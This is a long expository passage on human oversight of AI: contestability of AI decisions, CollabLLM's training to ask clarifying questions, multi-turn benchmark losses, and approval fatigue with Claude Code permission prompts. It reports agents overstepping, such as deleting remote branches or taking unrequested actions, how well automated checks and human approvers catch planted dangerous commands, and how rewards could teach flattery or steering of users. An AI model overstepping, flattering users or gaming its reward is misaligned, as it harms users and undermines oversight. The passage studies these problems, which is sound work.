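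Apart from accuracy, another reason to give people the final say is that some decisions depend on their values. A model might predict more accurately than a doctor how long a patient will live with and without surgery. But whether the extra months are worth the pain depends on what the patient values, so an accurate prediction can't settle the choice, and the patient should decide.

People affected by an AI system's decision may also want to challenge it. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, call the ability to do so contestability. They found that most research is about explaining decisions and only occasionally about letting users contest them. Studies of more active forms of control mostly involve low-risk uses such as education and leisure, although people have more reason to contest a medical or legal decision.

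People can have a right to contest decisions without a person having the final say over every case. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant needs a reviewer who can look at new evidence and reverse the refusal. The bank can provide this without having an employee approve every decision.

Reviewing only contested cases can also make overrides more accurate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan decisions with 99% accuracy, and applicants contest 40 of them, including 8 of the 10 errors. The model is right in only 80% of the contested cases, so a reviewer improves accuracy if they are more than 4 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. A reviewer checking all 1,000 decisions would have to be more than 99 times as likely. But applicants contest only decisions that hurt them, so a bank would have to find wrongly approved loans in some other way. Some applicants also won't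 know they can contest a decision, or won't have the time.

### When a veto only shifts blame

Employers may also want a person to make the final decision so that somebody is accountable for it. In the first example, a hospital that kept the doctor's final say only for this reason would accept five more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. Accountability alone would not help those five patients, but the hospital might still be justified if the doctor also prevented the most harmful errors or took patients' wishes into account.

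Giving a doctor the final say is even harder to justify if the doctor has no real control. Suppose a radiologist has 20 seconds per scan, can accept the model's answer with one click, and must write a paragraph to override it. If the model and the doctor miss a tumour, the hospital can point to the doctor who approved the result, though the doctor had little chance of catching the error. The veto has shifted the blame from the people who bought the system and set the pace of work to the person with the least power to change either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns against keeping a human in the loop only "ceremonially" in research.

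This objection doesn't apply to a radiologist who has enough time, can see the evidence and is free to disagree. The number of overrides is a poor guide to whether a radiologist works under these conditions, because someone who almost never overrides an excellent model may be right not to. A hospital could find out by occasionally inserting scans with known errors in the model's advice and counting how many errors the radiologist catches. If the radiologist catches almost none, the hospital shouldn't hold them responsible for the errors that get through.

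## CollabLLM: training conversational models to ask before they answer

A decision aid answers a question set in advance, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, but people often give a conversational model only part of a request at first and add the rest as they go. The model may guess the missing part wrongly. CollabLLM, a training method from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, aims to make models ask for the missing part instead of guessing.

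### How models get lost in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model receives a request in pieces. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into several short messages. In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, the target and the melting in separate messages. The correct answer is 5 hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 3.

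GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and the researchers scored the model on its best attempt. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with about 100 instructions for each, and ran every conversation ten times.

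Every model did worse when the instructions came in pieces, with an average drop of 39%. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Complete instruction | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 |
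| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The rewording explains little of this. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original score. Two models also translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time about as well as they did when given the whole document. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas the melting changes the whole answer to Jay's problem.

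### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts and conclude that models lose much more reliability than ability. They call a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in good runs, but from 68 to 24 in bad runs.

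This conclusion partly reflects how they measured unreliability. In four of the six tasks, a run either succeeds or fails, so a model that solves an instruction in two runs out of ten has the same 90th percentile score (100) and 10th percentile score (0) as a model that solves it in eight. If splitting an instruction cuts a model's successes from ten to two, the whole loss shows up as unreliability, though most people would say the model had become bad at the task. The high aptitude scores do show that a second try is often worthwhile.

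Models seem to do worse when they answer early. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The early answerers did worse despite having more attempts. Laban and colleagues think that models fill gaps with assumptions and then keep building on them. Correct programs from these conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs from complete instructions, perhaps because they contained code left over from earlier guesses. But harder problems might lead to both early answers and failure, so timing may not be the whole cause.

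Once a conversation has gone wrong, repeating the request helps only partly. In four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave instructions in pieces, 76.6 when the user also restated them all at the end, and 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize their requirements, then paste the summary into a new chat. In the version published in 2026, they add that warning models about incomplete instructions raised scores by only about 1%.

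### Newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss depended on both the model and the task, and a high score with complete instructions didn't predict a small loss. They also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. This raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale, and by about 0.07 in a smaller controlled set. A model's own earlier replies therefore lower its scores in some conversations but make little difference in many others.

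The loss was smaller on factual questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 multi-fact questions across several messages. Ten models, again including GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 17% when they answered from memory and 11.7% when software searched for relevant documents using all the user's messages so far. Unreliability, the variation in answers from run to run, rose by 47%.

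Several other tests show weaker results in conversation:

- GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single replies, according to *TurnWise* (2026).
- In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may simply be harder.
- In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the model that graded the answers couldn't see the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked some good answers as wrong.

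Scale Labs reports that Gemini 3 Pro has the best score, 65.67, on MultiChallenge, a benchmark made up entirely of longer conversations. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.22 points more than GPT-5.

So the problem had shrunk by 2026 but remained. The newest models in the tests that compare the same task in both forms are GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Models released since then may lose less.

### Why a guess can score better than a question

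Developers train conversational models partly on human ratings. Raters compare several possible next replies in a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this method favours complete but presumptuous answers, because raters never see what a clarifying question would have led to.

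Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The model could guess what the user wants and write a function that also changes everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the". Or it could ask whether the user wants every word exactly as it appears, which this user does. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the two replies might compare like this:

| | Guess | Question |
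|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the first reply | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Correctness of the code after three turns | 0 | 1 |

The guess looks better at first because it contains a working program. After three turns, the user has noticed the missing capitals and had them restored, but the program still removes common words. Training a model on the second row instead of the first teaches it to ask rather than guess.

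This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to check for commercial models because developers rarely publish their training data. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the loss comes from misunderstanding what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. The best evidence comes from experiments that change how small models learn.

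### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation:

1. The model produces a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user. It has a goal, such as a particular program or article, and continues the conversation with the model for a few turns.
3. Software scores the whole conversation.
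4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the same reply, and the average score becomes that reply's reward.
5. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward for the model's reply *m<sub>j</sub>* at turn *j* is

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f}\left[R^*(t_j^h \cup \{m_j\} \cup t_j^f \mid g)\right]$$

Here *t<sub>j</sub><sup>h</sup>* is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, *g* is the user's goal, and *t<sub>j</sub><sup>f</sup>* is one possible continuation. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over continuations. *R*\* scores a whole conversation *t*:

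$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\,1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term compares the final solution from the conversation with *y<sub>g</sub>*, a correct solution for the goal. The second term penalizes length by λ for each token (a word or part of a word) that the user must read or write, up to a maximum of 1. For the last term, another language model rates qualities such as how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

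The rule Horvitz proposed for LookOut also compares acting with asking, but someone has to supply a utility for each outcome. CollabLLM instead estimates the value of a question by simulating how the conversation might continue.

Suppose λ is 0.0005, so that 1,000 tokens cost 0.5. The table continues the example, and adds another user who really does want lower case and no common words:

| User wants | First reply | Solution | Length | Engagement | Total |
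|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | Guess | 0 | −0.45 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Every word | Question | 1 | −0.20 | 0.7 | 1.50 |
| Cleaned-up text | Guess | 1 | −0.15 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| Cleaned-up text | Question | 1 | −0.20 | 0.7 | 1.50 |

For the user who wants every word, asking the question earns the higher reward, as it should. The user who wants cleaned-up text would have been happy with the guess, so the question only wastes time. It still earns the higher reward because the judge rates the conversation as more engaging. Without the engagement term, the guess would score 0.85 and the question 0.80. Training with this formula can therefore teach a model to ask unnecessary questions if the judge gives higher engagement ratings just because a question was asked.

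### What the tests of CollabLLM found

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. They compared it with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions. These are the results for the version that kept learning from new simulated conversations by comparing pairs of replies:

| | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
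|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing articles, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports that CollabLLM's best results were 18.5% better than the stronger comparison model's on task performance and 46.3% better on interactivity. The 18.5% is an average of relative gains, so a rise in maths from 12.5% to 16.5% counts as a 32% gain, though CollabLLM still failed most problems. The interactivity figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a language model assigned the scores and CollabLLM had been trained with rewards based on a similar judgement.

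Another experiment varied how many future turns the reward covered. Training with rewards based only on the immediate reply worked less well than training with rewards from simulated conversations, even when both used the same formula. This is better evidence that accounting for later turns matters. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. CollabLLM users rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57% gave a 9 or more, compared with 39% for the original model.

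This is the most useful test because the users were real. But participants judged their own documents, so people who enjoyed the conversation may also have rated the result more highly. The study also required at least eight turns, so someone satisfied with a first draft after two turns couldn't stop. This probably put an assistant that answers immediately at a disadvantage. The study covered only writing, where people often discover what they want as they go.

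### Labelling a reply by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues had used a similar idea a few months earlier for short factual questions. They collected several people's intended answers to the same question, then scored each possible reply by how many of those people would end up with the right answer.

Suppose three people ask a question about "football", and two of them mean soccer. An answer about soccer satisfies those two. If the model first asks which sport they mean, it can give all three the right answer. If it asks whether they mean men's or women's football and then talks about soccer anyway, it satisfies only two, the same number as the direct answer. The method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, so it never rewards a useless question, whereas CollabLLM's engagement term could.

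The researchers measured how well the final answers matched the intended ones with an F1 score, here from 0 to 100. All the models in this table except those in the first row always ask a question:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Learned from examples of questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also trained on scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
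| Also trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the question alone gave mixed results, while scoring the answers that followed helped all three models. This supports the suspicion that raters who see only one reply can't easily recognise a good question.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could either ask or answer, but it learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random with the same number of direct answers. Its F1 score was 24.3, against 23.4 for random choices. The model was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right.

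Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tackled the problem that Laban and colleagues had described. They first trained models to wait or ask until they had the whole request. This made the models wait too much, so a second stage uses two copies of the same model. One copy sees the whole request in a single message, and the other learns to give the same final answer after receiving the request in pieces. On school maths problems, five small models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

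No stronger model taught them to solve the problems, so they must already have had the ability. This supports the view that models get lost because of how they behave in conversation. However, the benchmark favors a model that waits, because the simulated user always supplies every piece of information eventually. A request for a birthday speech has no such fixed list, and a model could always ask for something else.

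### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in these studies are unusually cooperative. In the test by Laban and colleagues, they never changed their minds, gave up or forgot an important detail. The researchers therefore think their results probably underestimate the problem. They cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people who were given complete instructions to pass on through a chat communicated everything only 34% of the time.

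The bias could also go the other way, because Laban and colleagues split instructions as finely as they could, while many real users put most of what matters in their first message. When they tested coarser splits with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across just two messages caused a large drop in performance, but this test used only 31 unusually complex instructions.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user had access to the answer, which real users don't. When Llama 3 asked a question before answering, its score on unambiguous questions rose from 31.2 to 42.9, though there was nothing to clarify. The researchers take this as a sign that such questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user gave hints. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down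 the possibilities without naming it. Someone who wants to know who wrote a song usually can't give the model such hints.

CollabLLM's study with real people answers part of this objection, since the benefits carried over to people the model hadn't trained with. But one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, which a simulated user can repeat without getting annoyed.

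### How often assistants ask, and when people want them to

Most assistants rarely ask. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs by Shaikh and colleagues, who found people 15 times as likely as language models to ask follow-up questions. In their own tests on database queries and software commands, models usually attempted an answer in their first reply. Wu and colleagues measured this more directly with questions about a passage of text, some of them ambiguous:

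| Share of questions where the model asked for clarification | GPT-4o | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 15% | 53% |
| Clear questions | 4% | 28% |

Which model is better depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If 100 of 1,000 user questions were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about 53 of those and 249 of the 900 clear ones, while GPT-4o would do so on about 15 and 40. CollabLLM would prevent more misunderstandings, but about five out of six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. If half the user questions were ambiguous, about two-thirds of CollabLLM's clarifying questions would be useful.

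In the writing study, people liked questions that helped them focus on a part of the story or raised something they hadn't considered. They disliked repetition. The assistant that had been told to ask questions, but not trained to, annoyed one participant by asking "the same questions over and over", and people took longer with it than with the original model. But a participant also complained that the original model agreed with nearly everything and offered no discussion.

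CollabLLM's reward accounts for the effort of answering questions only roughly. "What do you want readers to feel?" may take several minutes to answer well, while "Python 3?" takes a second. Both questions are short, so the length penalty is almost the same for both. The penalty also stops growing once it reaches 1, at 2,000 tokens in the example, so further questions add nothing to it.

There is little evidence on whether stronger models ask better questions. The two reasoning models Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models and wrote replies that were 33% longer. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let it reason more. These results suggest that extra reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model ask questions, but they don't compare the quality of the questions.

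A stronger model should need to ask fewer questions about facts it can look up or preferences that nearly everyone shares. But however capable it is, it can't infer from "write a speech for my brother" whether the brother would enjoy a joke about his divorce, so the user has to supply that. This makes clarifying questions a longer-lasting form of control than checking the model's work, provided the model can identify what information is missing and the user is willing to answer.

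### When a model learns to steer

A model trained to please users over a whole conversation might also learn to influence what they want. It could persuade someone to accept an easier task or praise their ideas so they enjoy the exchange.

CollabLLM partly protects against the first of these, because the simulated user's goal stays fixed and the reward compares the final solution with that goal. A model that talks the user into a different article loses points. But the engagement score has no such check, so flattery could raise it without improving the article.

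The protection also depends on having a correct solution to check against, which benchmark maths problems provide but most real conversations don't. A company that trained on its customers' chats would need a substitute, such as their ratings or how long they kept talking. A model could then raise its score by lowering users' expectations, because they might still leave satisfied.

There is no direct evidence that CollabLLM does this, and Wu and colleagues didn't test for it. Related behaviour is common in current models, however. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models for undesirable behaviour, including flattery, by having them continue real conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of the checks, and only Grok 4.7 did better, at 20.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used a flattering tone far more often in these longer conversations than in opening replies. The test doesn't show why, so it can't tell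 us whether rewards for whole conversations would make flattery worse. (Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge.)

A developer could check whether the model steers people by asking them to write down what they want before they start, then having someone else compare that note with the result. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because good questions also change people's minds. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". Asking people a week later whether they still prefer the result to their original idea would help tell the two apart.

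## Claude Code: what people catch when they approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for permission before it acts, whereas CollabLLM asks them what they want before it answers. If a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a failing test, it reads files, edits some of them and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from starting a test to deleting a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally stopped by default before every file change and shell command to wait for the user's approval.

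Approving an agent's actions is level 5 on the ladder of automation, so it protects users only if they keep recognising and refusing harmful commands. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so they may have to judge commands hundreds of times.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of prompts according to that post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't by themselves show that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them.

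People's own accounts of their habits are more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

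Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

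Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace checking the commands, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

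### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

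Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead. These were the results (Anthropic's other figures imply the 137 and the 110):

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones (89.6%), which is 800 more than the testers alone and 6 more than the check alone.

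The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too. People would be more useful if they noticed what the check missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

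Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have assumed the agent had a good reason for it, which would be automation bias. Others may not have cared about a computer that wasn't theirs.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if people can use it with fewer interruptions. The company published the experiment in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default, and the post doesn't list the planted commands. The result is still too large to dismiss, but another group should repeat the experiment.

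The test environment may have made the testers less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might have refused some of the commands they approved if the agent had been running on their own laptops. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual.

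The planted commands also differed from the mistakes agents usually make, which tend to look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

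Users should have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The 52 cases included actions that Anthropic employees had refused, so people reviewing their own work do catch some of them. The experiment with paid testers couldn't measure this advantage because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted.

A fair comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every action would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Anthropic doesn't give this rate for the experiment, but the earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

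Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the check prevented no harmful actions.

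Willison (2026), an independent programmer, comments on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it still lets 11% through. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about security.

### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

No independent replication seems to have appeared, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a related experiment. In it, 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

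| | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model clears some actions, person decides the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People asked to approve every action blocked far more than Anthropic's paid testers did. The first group had only 18 prompts to answer, could understand all of them and had no other work to do. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad, for example, that the assistant offered to call the airport.

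In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, who still approved 46% of them. So reducing the number of prompts didn't by itself make people more sceptical.

The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups isn't fully randomized. Their choices still suggest that people prefer to decide case by case, even if they will probably say yes.

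### What a prompt lets people judge

Even an attentive user can judge an action only by what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

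The same command can also be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. Instructions stored in the project determine what it deletes, so someone who reads only the command can't know whether it is safe. A better approval prompt would list the files the command would delete.

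According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. The most informative displays are plan summaries and diffs, which show the lines of a file that would change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, but a diff also gives them something concrete to check.

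### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which it says suggests that people examine plans more closely.

People may review plans more carefully than commands, but the rejection rates alone can't show it. If 35% of plans need changes and 0.1% of commands are dangerous, perfect reviewers would reject exactly those shares while reading both with equal care. A user may also reject a good plan after thinking of something to add. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant errors in plans as well.

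Reviewing plans is still worthwhile because a plan is in ordinary language, it comes before the agent has done any work, and one decision covers many steps. A plan also concerns what users want, which is what they know best. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they had asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky command.

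But a plan can't show every danger. "Remove old branches" is a sensible step, and the problem appears only when the agent writes a command that deletes them from the shared server. Reviewing plans can therefore replace many decisions about the direction of the work, but the commands still need a separate check.

### Planning together with an agent

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people improve an agent's plans. Their 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it carried out the plan, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows how often the result was correct, on average and for three of the tasks:

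| | Neither | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Flawed plan, agent misses a transaction | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Good plan, agent usually follows it well | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Good plan, agent usually picks the wrong trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Three of the six plans were flawed, but editing clearly helped with only one of them. In that plan, a single step combined two transactions, and the agent carried out just one. With the other two, people who could only edit the plan got the right result less often than people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent's actions (66% against 78%, and 36% against 44%), though these differences could be due to chance. Editing also made the good plans worse on average. Correcting the agent's actions helped when it made a mistake that wasn't in the plan.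 Overall, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the differences between the averages could be due to chance. As with decision aids, people's changes helped only where they corrected more errors than they introduced.

People also struggled to recognise bad plans. For the three flawed plans, the share of participants whose trust matched the plan's quality ranged from 3% to 27%, depending on the task and group. He et al. suggest that the plans were plausible enough to mislead participants. Taking part in both stages was also more mentally demanding.

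However, the researchers wrote the participants' tasks and judged the plans against them. People planning their own trip would have preferences that no such test can score. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that browses the web and writes code. The prototype writes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before accepting. When twelve people tried it on tasks such as ordering a pizza, they usually edited the plans to add their own preferences.

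Magentic-UI asks for approval much less often than Claude Code originally did. Its developers classify each type of action by whether it can be undone. The agent can scroll a page without approval but needs it to upload a file. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, another model determines whether the action needs approval. Study participants wanted to approve payments, but half thought it was unnecessary to approve each item added to a shopping cart.

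People who watched the agent didn't always correct it. One participant noticed that it was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The developers also tested Magentic-UI with a simulated user on 162 research questions. It solved 30.3% alone and 51.9% with the simulated user's help, though it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, and it gave the final answer itself on 18% of them. The test shows that an agent can benefit from a knowledgeable helper, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary user would help.

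Plans often have to change once work has begun. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. The researcher can assign each step to either of them, edit the result of a step and revise the remaining steps. In a study with 16 researchers, Cocoa was easier to steer than a chat assistant and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it for a week in their own work and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. These studies involved literature research, where a poor step wastes time but rarely destroys anything.

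### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how supervision differs with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. For people with around 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.)

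Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they worked this way. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

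People who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily catch more of its dangerous actions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting works well for these problems because a user who stops the agent after a minute loses only a minute's work, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react.

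The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer people a choice between approaches, which again lets them decide what they want.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment with paid testers supports that criticism, but it doesn't show that monitoring works better, because nobody planted dangerous actions for people who were only monitoring.

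### Automated approval by default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on at first. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps the following week.

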